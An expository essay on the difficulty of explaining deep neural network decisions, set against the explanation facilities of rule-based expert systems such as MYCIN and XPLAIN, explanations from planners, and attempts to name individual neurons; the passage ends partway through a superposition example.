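# Why explanations are hard to generate for opaque deep neural networks

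## What a generated explanation needs, and what a neural network stores

An explanation generator is a computer program that takes a model and one of its decisions, such as a refused loan or a label on a photograph, and outputs the reasons for that decision. The field that studies these programs is called explainable artificial intelligence. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field to work on expert systems more than three decades earlier and attributes its revival to ethical concerns and users' lack of trust.

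Much of the present difficulty in generating explanations comes from deep neural networks. A deep network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it uses. The resulting model is opaque because its internal states have no meaning that a person can use directly, even though anyone with access can read all of its numbers.

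### The three steps of an explanation

To explain a decision, a generator has to select the causes that mattered, name them in words its audience uses, and state how they led to the result.

An explanation has to be selective because hardly anyone who asks for one wants a complete list of causes. Miller surveyed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and found that people pick one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number. He also found that someone who asks why event P happened wants to know why it happened instead of some other event Q, often left unspoken, which he calls the foil. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, give the example of an image recogniser that labels a picture "indigo bunting", a blue bird. The colour is a good answer if the foil is a chickadee, but if the foil is a pair of denim trousers, the answer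 ought to mention wings and a beak. *Explainable AI* (2017), a short paper on the same research, repeats the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a foil also makes explaining easier, because the explainer need only understand the difference between the two cases and can leave other causes unknown.

How an explanation should name a cause depends on who is asking. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, distinguish expert users, who build or modify a network, from lay users, who include the people whose data it processes. An engineer fixing a network may be satisfied with the number of the faulty component, while someone refused a loan wants to know which fact about their finances counted against them. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, argued that the methods then available for deep networks served programmers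 but did not answer the public's "why" questions.

The remaining step is to turn a list of causes into an explanation. A reader given only "hooked beak" doesn't know whether the beak raised or lowered the score for a species, whether it mattered only in combination with the colour, or what would have happened without it. Weld and Bansal therefore define a model as intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to one feature will change the output.

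Psychologists divide the process somewhat differently. *XAI-P-T* (2020), a brief review, summarises Miller's account as a cognitive process, in which people generate, select and evaluate causes, and a social process, in which they pass knowledge on to a listener. Naming the causes is not a separate step, presumably because people already think about the causes of everyday events in words. A program that explains a neural network does not start with causes that are already in words.

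### A photograph of an albatross

A convolutional network, a type of deep network long used for images, might receive a photograph of a seabird and output the label "Laysan albatross". If a birdwatcher asks why, the answer she wants is that the bird has a hooked yellow beak, a white neck and a black back.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), which uses 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, distinguishes explanations from descriptions and definitions. A description of an albatross photograph (a large bird with a white neck, in the water) fits other species equally well. A definition of the species may include traits that the photograph does not show, such as the white belly. An explanation has to mention traits that are visible in the photograph and distinguish the species. A western grebe also has a white neck, so its red eye is crucial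 for telling it from the albatross.

Hendricks and colleagues also distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrived at its output (for example, that filter 2 has a high activation), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose to generate justifications because these may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. Their albatross sentence, which a second network composed, is therefore not guaranteed to describe what happened inside the classifier.

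### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it states what caused the model's output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Suppose the classifier chose its label because of the open sea behind the bird. The sentence about the beak, neck and back would still be true of the bird, and the birdwatcher would probably accept it, but it would be unfaithful because it gives the wrong reason for the label.

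Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers conflate plausibility and faithfulness. They describe a judge who receives a program's prediction about reoffending along with its reasons, and who believes those reasons reflect how the program works. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that setting.

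People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Better performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, a text classifier's explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, trust the right answers more, and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers.

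Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. For the albatross, those inputs might be versions of the photograph with a straight beak instead of a hooked one, or a lawn instead of the sea. If nearly every albatross photograph shows the sea, an observer can predict the label on ordinary pictures about equally well from either "it has a hooked yellow beak" or "it is at sea", and only a picture with one of these features but not the other can show which explanation is wrong.

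Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will be faithful in every case, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They call for judging faithfulness by degree instead, since a method may be faithful enough for one task, or for one group of similar inputs, but fail elsewhere.

An explanation can be local, covering a single decision, or global, covering the whole model. Weld and Bansal compare a local explanation to a doctor giving the reasons for one patient's diagnosis without reciting all of her medical knowledge. A global explanation of the bird classifier would have to describe how the network tells all 200 species apart. Ras and colleagues note that rules for a single input and its neighbourhood are more faithful than rules for every possible input, and that lay users mostly ask for local explanations. However, a local explanation for one albatross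 may not hold for another.

### How a convolutional network computes a label

A photograph enters a neural network as a grid of numbers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all.

The basic operation uses a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The filter below has weights of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so its output is large wherever a bright area on the left meets a dark area on the right. The example patch is only four pixels square to keep the sums short, with one value per pixel, from 0 for black to 9 for white. It might come from where the albatross's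 white neck borders a strip of its black back, with bright sky beyond.

```
patch               filter

9   1   1   8       1   0   -1
9   1   1   8       1   0   -1
9   2   1   8       1   0   -1
8   2   1   8
```

The filter fits onto this patch in four positions. At the top left, its output is (9 + 9 + 9) − (1 + 1 + 1) = 24. One step to the right, the positive weights lie on the dark strip and the negative weights lie on the sky. The output there is (1 + 1 + 2) − (8 + 8 + 8) = −20. The two lower positions give 23 and −19.

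The next operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so the four outputs become 24, 0, 23 and 0. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block. Here that leaves a single 24, which indicates a bright-to-dark edge somewhere in the patch but no longer indicates where.

A layer applies many filters in parallel. Each filter produces its own grid of outputs, called a channel, and the next layer's filters run over those channels instead of the picture. A filter applied at every position is usually called a neuron, and the number it outputs is its activation. Stacking layers increases the area of the picture that each output depends on. Two layers of 3×3 filters cover 5×5 pixels, and three cover 7×7, so a neuron in a later layer can depend on a large part of the bird. In Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer network, five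 rounds of pooling shrink the grid from 224 positions a side to 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512.

Three final layers, in which every incoming number contributes to every output, convert what remains into one score per class. The original network has 1,000 classes; a version for the bird photographs would have 200. A last formula, the softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities p:

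p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are only three species, and the albatross scores 5, the grebe 3 and a gull 1. The probabilities are then 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent, and the output label is "Laysan albatross".

The filters of a real network come from training rather than being written by hand. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the classification error, and Simonyan and Zisserman ran 370,000 such steps on 1.3 million labelled photographs. Each label gave the class of a photograph, but nothing in the procedure specified which properties a filter in the middle of the network should pick out, or rewarded filters that happened to match an English word.

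### The execution trace

This computation can be inspected in full, because Simonyan and Zisserman released the weights of their two best networks. Anyone can run a photograph through one of them and print every multiplication, but the printout would be long. An ordinary layer in the middle of the network receives 256 channels and produces 256, and each of its filters has a 3×3 grid of weights for every incoming channel, so the layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. It applies them at 56 × 56 positions, which takes about 1.85 billion multiplications per photograph. The whole 16-layer network has 138 million weights.

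*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) judges explanations by completeness and interpretability. A complete explanation accurately describes how the system operates, and an interpretable one is simple enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary meaningful to her. A record of all operations and weights is perfectly complete. One line might show that, at row 31 and column 17, channel 9 contributed 0.82 × −0.013 to channel 143. The birdwatcher learns nothing from such lines, however many she reads. The record includes every cause without selecting any, describes none of them in words, and shows how they led to the result only as a sum of products.

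Some models are much easier to explain. Ras and colleagues observe that a person can find the explanation for a decision tree's output by following its inference, but cannot do this with a deep network. If one branch of a tree for identifying birds tests whether the beak is hooked, the record already contains the words the explanation needs. Programs with explicit rules have the same advantage.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has reached a related conclusion about automated decisions on people. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of a computed credit score. The Court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that the company could tell the customer how much the result would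 have changed with different personal data. An execution trace is a detailed step-by-step description of a decision, and according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, such a description is also insufficient under paragraph 59 of the judgment.

### Secrecy, size and missing names

People call a model a black box for several reasons, and each has a different remedy. The simplest reason is secrecy. Weld and Bansal mention commercial image-recognition services that return labels but do not let customers inspect the model, and the Austrian case involved trade secrets. Disclosing the information removes this obstacle, whether it goes to the public or, as the Court ruled, to an authority or court that weighs the interests at stake. Disclosure would not help with the albatross network, because its weights are already public.

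A model can be too large for a reader to understand even when every part has a name. Weld and Bansal describe a simple text classifier that adds up evidence from thousands of words to decide whether a passage is positive or negative. No one could recite the whole model, but a user can look up the weight of any word, and its sign and magnitude show how the word affects the result. They also discuss planning programs that search through long sequences of actions. A reader may understand each action, but there are too many combinations to follow. Summaries and local explanations help with such models because they can reuse names that the model already contains.

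The internal channels of a deep network have no names, so even a small part of the network is hard to explain. A single filter from the middle layer above has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, few enough to read in an afternoon. The reader would still not know what the filter picks out, because each weight refers to an unnamed incoming channel, and the filters behind that channel refer to other unnamed channels, back to the pixels. In practice, missing names and large size occur together. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues put ResNet, a popular image classifier, at about 50 million weights and 10 billion operations per picture.

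### Weld and Bansal's argument

Weld and Bansal base a general argument on the absence of names. A good explanation should be easy to understand and faithful. A complete trace of a network with millions of nodes is too complex for anyone to understand, so the explainer must simplify it, which always makes the explanation less faithful. The explainer must then choose which terms to use.

Weld and Bansal reject explanations in terms of pixels, the network's only input, because pixels are too low-level to mean anything to users. The birdwatcher cannot use the fact that the pixel at row 112, column 87 was yellow. If the bird had sat slightly further to the left, the explanation would have been about a different pixel, although the reason for the label might have been the same.

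The hidden layers seem to be a better source, but the features they hold come without definitions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Deep networks are powerful because training finds more useful features than people had managed to define by hand. According to Weld and Bansal, the features that make deep networks accurate also make them inscrutable, "exactly because we do not know what those hidden features denote".

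An explainer can use a vocabulary that comes from outside the network. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, describes a photograph in terms of regions marked out by a separate program. A person can recognise some of these regions, but the program draws them without regard to how the classifier works. Weld and Bansal think there is probably no better option when the model's internals are inaccessible, and they expect any explanation in that case to lack faithfulness.

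Weld and Bansal's argument rests on a gap in knowledge that research can narrow. They themselves cite layers that function as edge or pattern detectors, and an automatic method that matches a network's internals with labelled objects, parts and textures. A reliable dictionary of hidden features would greatly weaken the argument. It is less clear whether one is possible, because some neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Weld and Bansal add that important features may be intangible, as textures often are, in which case an explanation would have to invent a term or show the reader a patch of the image.

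### The higher-level model

If the trace is unusable and pixels are too low a level, the explainer needs a more abstract description than either. A higher-level model describes how decisions come about using a few variables, each standing for something its users already have a word for. A property that people have a word for, such as "hooked beak", is a concept. For the birds, a higher-level model might have five variables (beak shape, beak colour, neck colour, back colour and eye colour) and a rule that gives the species for each combination.

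The definition has two parts, and neither is enough alone. An engineer might compress the state of the network into five numbers that still determine the label, but if the numbers had no names, the birdwatcher would learn as little from them as from the 138 million weights. The text classifier has the opposite problem. Its thousands of variables are words, so they all have names, but there are too many to fit in a sentence. The people who receive the explanation also have to know the words it uses. An ornithologist would understand "culmen", the ridge of the upper beak, but it would puzzle a tourist.

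With a model of this kind, the three steps are short. The generator compares the albatross with the foil on five variables and selects those that differ. The variables already have names, and the rule connects them to the label. A person can also spot errors more easily. Weld and Bansal describe a model, from Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of death as a sum of 56 components, one of which showed that a history of asthma lowered the risk. A physician would find that absurd. The researchers re-examined the data and concluded that asthma patients had typically received prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems. An expert could correct the model by setting the asthma term to zero.

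The pneumonia model's inputs, such as age and asthma, already had names. A photograph's inputs are only pixels, and Weld and Bansal report that existing intelligible models perform much worse than deep networks on images, which can have millions of inputs. The five variables for the albatross would have to come either from inside the trained network or from people who build them in. An explanation that uses beak shape, for example, would be faithful to the network's decision only if beak shape affected the network's output.

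## How programs with explicit rules and plans explain their decisions

Research on explanation began with expert systems, which contained named variables from the start. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and applies them to individual cases. Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and which drugs to prescribe. Its designers thought users would accept it only if it gave reasonable explanations as well as good advice. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) contrasts MYCIN with the Bayesian diagnosis programs common at the time, which were hard for users to understand because they did not follow an expert's reasoning steps.

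### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

A MYCIN rule links conditions to a conclusion. According to one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and spherical, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it is Neisseria. The number is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions, if certain, support the conclusion.

The program works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules that reach conclusions about identity and tries them one by one. If a rule contains a condition whose truth is still unknown, settling that condition becomes a new goal with its own rules. When no rule can settle a goal, the program puts a question to the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe a consultation that had reached its fifteenth question, on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.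 The goals at that moment formed a stack:

```
goal: identity of organism 1
  rule 003 needs the category of organism 1
    rule 037 needs to know if the infection is from the hospital
      no rules for this, so question 15 goes to the doctor
```

Instead of answering MYCIN's question, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then printed the goal one level up, which was to determine the organism's category, and rule 037, which connects that goal to the question. The printout separated the conditions already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen) from the one still open, that the infection did not come from the hospital. If that condition also held, the rule gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up another level and printed rule 003.

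HOW moves down the stack. When the doctor asked how the program had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, the program cited rule 027, which gave evidence of 0.8 for this and 0.2 that the organism grows only without oxygen. For the gram stain, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

The English came from the rules. Every rule consisted of parts from a library of 60, and each part had a template with blanks for the details. For example, the condition `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` became "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". A new rule made from these parts therefore needed no new text.

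MYCIN could also explain why it had rejected an alternative conclusion. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program retrieved rule 033, the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and printed the condition that had failed. The rule required a spherical organism, and this one was a rod.

These answers cover all three steps of an explanation, using information that MYCIN already stored or could easily record. Its history of the consultation lists which rules succeeded and which condition caused each failure, so the generator can select the causes that mattered. The variables have names that doctors use. Each rule connects its conditions to a conclusion, and its certainty factor gives the strength of the connection.

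The explanations are also faithful, because MYCIN translates the same rules that it ran. A simpler approach is to store a prepared sentence next to each piece of code. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that programmers can change the code and the sentence independently, so the two may not match. But translation covers only what the rules contain. MYCIN's first procedure for selecting drugs was ordinary program code, so the explanation facility could not justify the drugs that procedure chose.

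### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under 8 years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, William Clancey (1993) recalls that soon after he joined the project in 1975, he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not understand why it was correct.

The medical reason for the rule is that tetracycline binds chemically in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contains none of this. A doctor who types WHY gets the rule, and one who types it again gets the goal above the rule, but repeating the question never produces the medical reason.

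The printed rule correctly explains why the program rejected the drug, because it caused the rejection. But the doctor may want to know why the rule is a good one. Clancey notes that an expert can violate a rule in an unusual case because she can reason about its justification. A doctor who knows only the age limit cannot weigh the harm it prevents, discoloured teeth, against the danger of a severe infection.

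The program could give good advice without including the reason for the rule. The steps between a child's age and the choice of drug are the same for every patient, so a single rule can skip them. Clancey found that physicians also often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or took a long time to come up with a tentative rationale. Interviewing experts about how they decide would therefore not necessarily have supplied the missing reasons.

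When Clancey used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON, he discovered how much the rules left out. Some rules need little justification because they state a fact about the world, such as that a male patient is not pregnant, or follow from a definition or from the properties that identify a class of organisms. Causal rules are harder to justify. One links a white blood cell count below 2.5 directly to three bacteria, including E. coli. To understand it, a student has to know that a low count means leukopenia, that leukopenia weakens the immune system, and that bacteria normally found in the body can then cause an infection. MYCIN has no variable for leukopenia, and its knowledge base does not state that E. coli is a bacterium.

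A designer who wanted to add the missing steps would have to decide where to stop, because each step can itself be explained. For tetracycline, the chain soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept, such as that people don't want black teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and also stored which pieces of knowledge were complex and which were important, so that it could fit its explanations to the user.

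Other reasons were hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism and meningitis, number 535, checks whether the patient has meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial, because the rule's author worked from the general to the specific. The rule also checks that the patient is over 17 before it asks about alcohol, since doctors assume that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN treats all these conditions alike, so it cannot explain why one comes before another. The order of the rules has no medical reason. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it may ask about alcohol before steroids only because rule 535 comes before the steroid rule, number 543.

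### NEOMYCIN and explicit strategy

Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, reorganised MYCIN's knowledge to separate the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts. The new program, also called NEOMYCIN, expresses the strategy as metarules, which determine what to do next. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version with 74 metarules grouped into 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis. None of the tasks or metarules mentions medicine.

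In one consultation about a woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea, NEOMYCIN asked whether she had a fever. In response to WHY, it printed that it was trying to decide whether she had an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later it asked about a biopsy result. It was again testing a hypothesis, this time tuberculosis, but it applied a different metarule. Its explanation stated only that the result would make tuberculosis more likely. The program can produce such answers because it records each task and metarule as it runs, then fills in a general template with the details of the case. It can also print the general principle without those details.

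The explanations still had gaps wherever the strategy was not explicit. Hasling and colleagues found that they could not adequately explain actions coded inside the program's functions, and they rewrote two of those functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules. They left justifying the metarules and explaining their order to future work. Their trials also showed that users had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. Making the strategy separate does not help explain the tetracycline rule, because the reason missing from that rule is a medical fact.

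### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the code

Swartout worked on a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Patients with low potassium or high calcium in their blood are more sensitive to the drug and need less of it. The original program could translate its own code into English, but the result mixed medical steps with record-keeping, such as adding a condition to a list. If a doctor asked why it was requesting the calcium level, it printed that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, but it could not give the reason for lowering the dose.

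In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program while he answered their questions himself. One asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The programmers had relied on knowledge like this when they wrote the code, but the code didn't need it to run. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

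His solution, XPLAIN, was to have a program write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. XPLAIN starts with a domain model, which states what causes what in the patient's body, and a set of domain principles, which are general methods. The principle for avoiding an overdose has three parts:

```
goal      anticipate drug toxicity
pattern   a finding causes a dangerous change, and
          more of the drug causes the same change
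method    if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose;
          otherwise, maintain the dose
```

The automatic programmer searches the domain model for facts that fit the pattern. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, because each increases the heart's automaticity (the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker), which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous change of rhythm. A higher dose of digitalis has the same effect. The automatic programmer then writes one piece of code for each match and repeats the process on the steps within the method until it reaches built-in operations. It stores every goal and the steps derived from it in a tree.

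When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN builds its answer from this record. The first sentence gives the goal of anticipating toxicity. The next two state the facts that matched the pattern: low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause fibrillation. The last describes the method, which is to give a smaller dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that compares calcium with potassium.

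The reasons stored in XPLAIN's domain model affect what the program does, unlike a comment. If the Stanford team had attached a sentence about teeth to the tetracycline rule, deleting it would not have changed any prescriptions. But if someone deletes the link between potassium and automaticity from XPLAIN's domain model and regenerates the program, low potassium no longer fits the pattern, and the new program lacks the code that lowers the dose.

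The tetracycline problem arose even though all of MYCIN's variables had names. A generator can only give reasons that its program represents in some form, and this also limits XPLAIN. Its answers stop at the built-in operations and at the causal links in the domain model, which are recorded without reasons. XPLAIN also doesn't clarify unclear terms. One participant in Swartout's trials was unsure whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was abnormal but unchanging.

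Clancey later doubted that a rule has one objectively correct justification that a program could store. By 1993 he thought people could find any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances changed. He recommended instead recording which shortcomings of an earlier model the rule was meant to fix.

### Why a planner rejected an alternative

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. For each action, it stores the preconditions that must hold before the action can take place, the action's effects, and often its cost. When someone asks why the planner did not choose an alternative (a foil), it can use this information to test the alternative and answer the question.

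A hospital robot, for example, might have to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The corridor would take 3 minutes but is closed for repairs. The route through the courtyard takes 9 minutes and the one through the basement takes 6, so the planner sends the robot through the basement. If a nurse asks why it didn't use the corridor, the planner checks the preconditions of that action and finds that one of them, that the corridor is open, does not hold. If she asks about the courtyard instead, every precondition holds, so the planner searches for the best plan that includes the courtyard and finds that the trip would take 3 minutes longer.

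*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a user's question, such as "why not the courtyard?", into an added constraint that the plan must use the courtyard. The planner then solves the problem again under that constraint. Both plans come from the same model, so the comparison reflects the basis for the planner's original choice.

### Correcting the user's model

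The nurse may be asking because her information is wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) treats explanation as the task of correcting the user's model until the plan makes sense in it. The robot's plan is optimal in the planner's model, and the explainer looks for changes to the user's model M that make it optimal there too. An explanation is complete if, after the changes,

C(π, M) = C*(M)

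where C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in the user's model and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in that model. The explainer could simply pass on every difference between the two models, but most of them may be irrelevant. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that works. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) defines it as the complete explanation with the fewest unit changes.

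Suppose the nurse falsely believes that the corridor is open, that the courtyard door is locked, and that the courtyard route would take 4 minutes if the door were unlocked. The table shows how her model changes as she learns the truth, with times in minutes.

| What she has learned | Corridor | Courtyard | Basement | Fastest route in her model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | locked | 6 | corridor |
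| The corridor is closed | closed | locked | 6 | basement |
| The corridor is closed and the courtyard is unlocked | closed | 4 | 6 | courtyard |
| The corridor is closed and the courtyard takes 9 minutes | closed | locked | 6 | basement |
| All three facts | closed | 9 | 6 | basement |

"The corridor is closed" is the minimally complete explanation. With that one correction, the basement takes 6 minutes in her model and nothing is faster. But she accepts the plan partly because she still believes the courtyard is locked. If a colleague mentions that the door is open, the plan will look wrong again. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls an explanation monotonic if no further information about the robot's model could undo its effect. The shortest monotonic explanation here is that the corridor is closed and the courtyard takes 9 minutes.

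The difference matters for faithfulness. The one-part explanation is true and names a real cause of the plan, but the nurse still rejects the courtyard for a different reason than the planner did. She thinks it is locked, whereas the planner rejected it because it was slow. A test of whether the plan now looks optimal to her cannot detect this mismatch.

Sometimes two corrections are equally small. If the robot were also too wide for the corridor, either that fact or the closure would be enough. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value some corrections more than others even when they are equivalent in theory, so length is only a rough guide to quality. The survey also notes that the "user's model" is only the system's estimate of what the user believes. If the nurse already knew about the corridor and was wondering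 about the courtyard, the robot would correct a mistake she had not made.

The survey describes model reconciliation as independent of how the models are represented, but a correction is useful only if the user can understand it. A user can understand "the corridor is closed" but not a changed weight in a neural network. Some researchers therefore attach a symbolic model to an opaque agent, and they must then also show that the model matches the agent.

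### Lipton's objection about size

Explicit rules can be too numerous to follow. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy set of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, if transparency means that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.

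MYCIN offers some support for this. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, a doctor asked how the program had used a single fact, whether an organism needed oxygen. The answer was accurate but hard to read, because it listed 17 rules by number: three that had used the fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had failed for other reasons.

The usual reply is that a user can ask about one named part at a time, as with Weld and Bansal's text classifier. The doctor using MYCIN picked rule 037 from the list and learned which condition had made it fail. MYCIN could also summarise its rules. When a user asked how it decides that an organism might be Pseudomonas aeruginosa, the program compared the relevant rules and printed what most of them had in common: the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape of the organism. Neither method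 works on a neural network whose neurons have no names, even a small one.

The reply is strongest for questions about a single part. A doctor might instead want to know the smallest set of facts that was enough to settle the diagnosis, regardless of the other facts. Reading the rules one at a time does not identify that set, because the rules interact. For some questions of this type, an exact answer can take too long to compute even for a decision tree.

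## Whether single neurons can be given names

MYCIN could print "gram stain" in its answers because a programmer had given that variable a name. In a neural network, the closest thing to a variable is a neuron. Feucht and Bau (2024) reason in *Neuron Interpretation* that individual neurons might represent something meaningful to later layers, because each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. If every neuron stood for exactly one concept, an explanation generator could find the neurons that mattered for a decision and look up their names in a dictionary.

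### Neurons in image models

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the photographs that activate it most and look for something they share. Feature visualization produces a new picture instead. A program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats this many times. The finished picture might be full of stripes, eyes or wheels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, early work concentrated on individual neurons, and researchers later began to visualize what many neurons represent jointly. A person still has to name what the photographs or generated pictures show.

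Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, automates the naming. It uses 63,305 images in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron in a convolutional layer, the program marks the areas where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent. It then compares those areas with the labelled areas for each concept:

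overlap score = area in both / area in either

If the neuron's areas add up to 400 pixels, the labelled beaks add up to 500, and 150 pixels belong to both, the score is 150 / (400 + 500 − 150) = 0.2. The neuron is named after its best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. If the two areas are equal in size, they need to share only 8 per cent of their pixels to score 0.04, so a neuron could be named "beak" even if 92 per cent of its strongest activations fell on something else. The program can also only use names on its list, so a neuron that responded to V-shaped outlines would get a different name, perhaps "cat", or none. However, the matches were more than chance. When Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which kept all the layer's information, fewer of the mixtures matched a concept.

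A neuron can match its name without affecting the output. To test whether it has an effect, researchers ablate it (switch it off), usually by setting its activation to zero. The newsletter article *what one neuron knows* describes a picture-generating network in which removing a single unit associated with trees reduced the number of trees by 53.3 per cent. But DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups, and found that easily interpretable ones, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than confusing ones. Meta AI (2020) compared studying such neurons to trying to understand a car's propulsion by studying its exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't move the car. A dictionary of only easily named neurons could therefore omit many of the causes of a decision.

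### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons seemed impossible to name because they responded to several things that appeared unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described one in InceptionV1, an image recogniser that Google developed in 2014. It responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). If a photograph showed a cat on the bonnet of a car, a high activation in this neuron would not indicate which of the two a generated explanation should mention.

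The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built small networks in which the origins of these neurons "can be fully understood", according to their research site, Transformer Circuits Thread.

### Five features in two dimensions

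Suppose a network has to represent five features, A to E, with only two neurons. The outputs of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The network can represent each feature as an arrow of length 1 from the origin of that plane, with 72° between neighbouring arrows. When only feature A is on, the neurons output the coordinates of the tip of A's arrow.

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two outputs by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adding the products. When only one feature is on, the result is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the arrow of the feature being read. With only A on, the reading is 1 for A, cos 72° = 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and cos 144° = −0.81 for C and D. The readings for the four absent features are interference. The layer can remove it by adding a bias of −0.31 to every reading and then applying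 a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

| Feature | Reading, only A on | After bias and ReLU, only A on | After bias and ReLU, A and B on | After bias and ReLU, A and C on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is on, the network recovers it, though at reduced strength. It also succeeds when the neighbours A and B are on together. But when A and C are on, they cancel each other's readings and both raise the reading for B, which lies between them, so the network outputs B instead of A and C.

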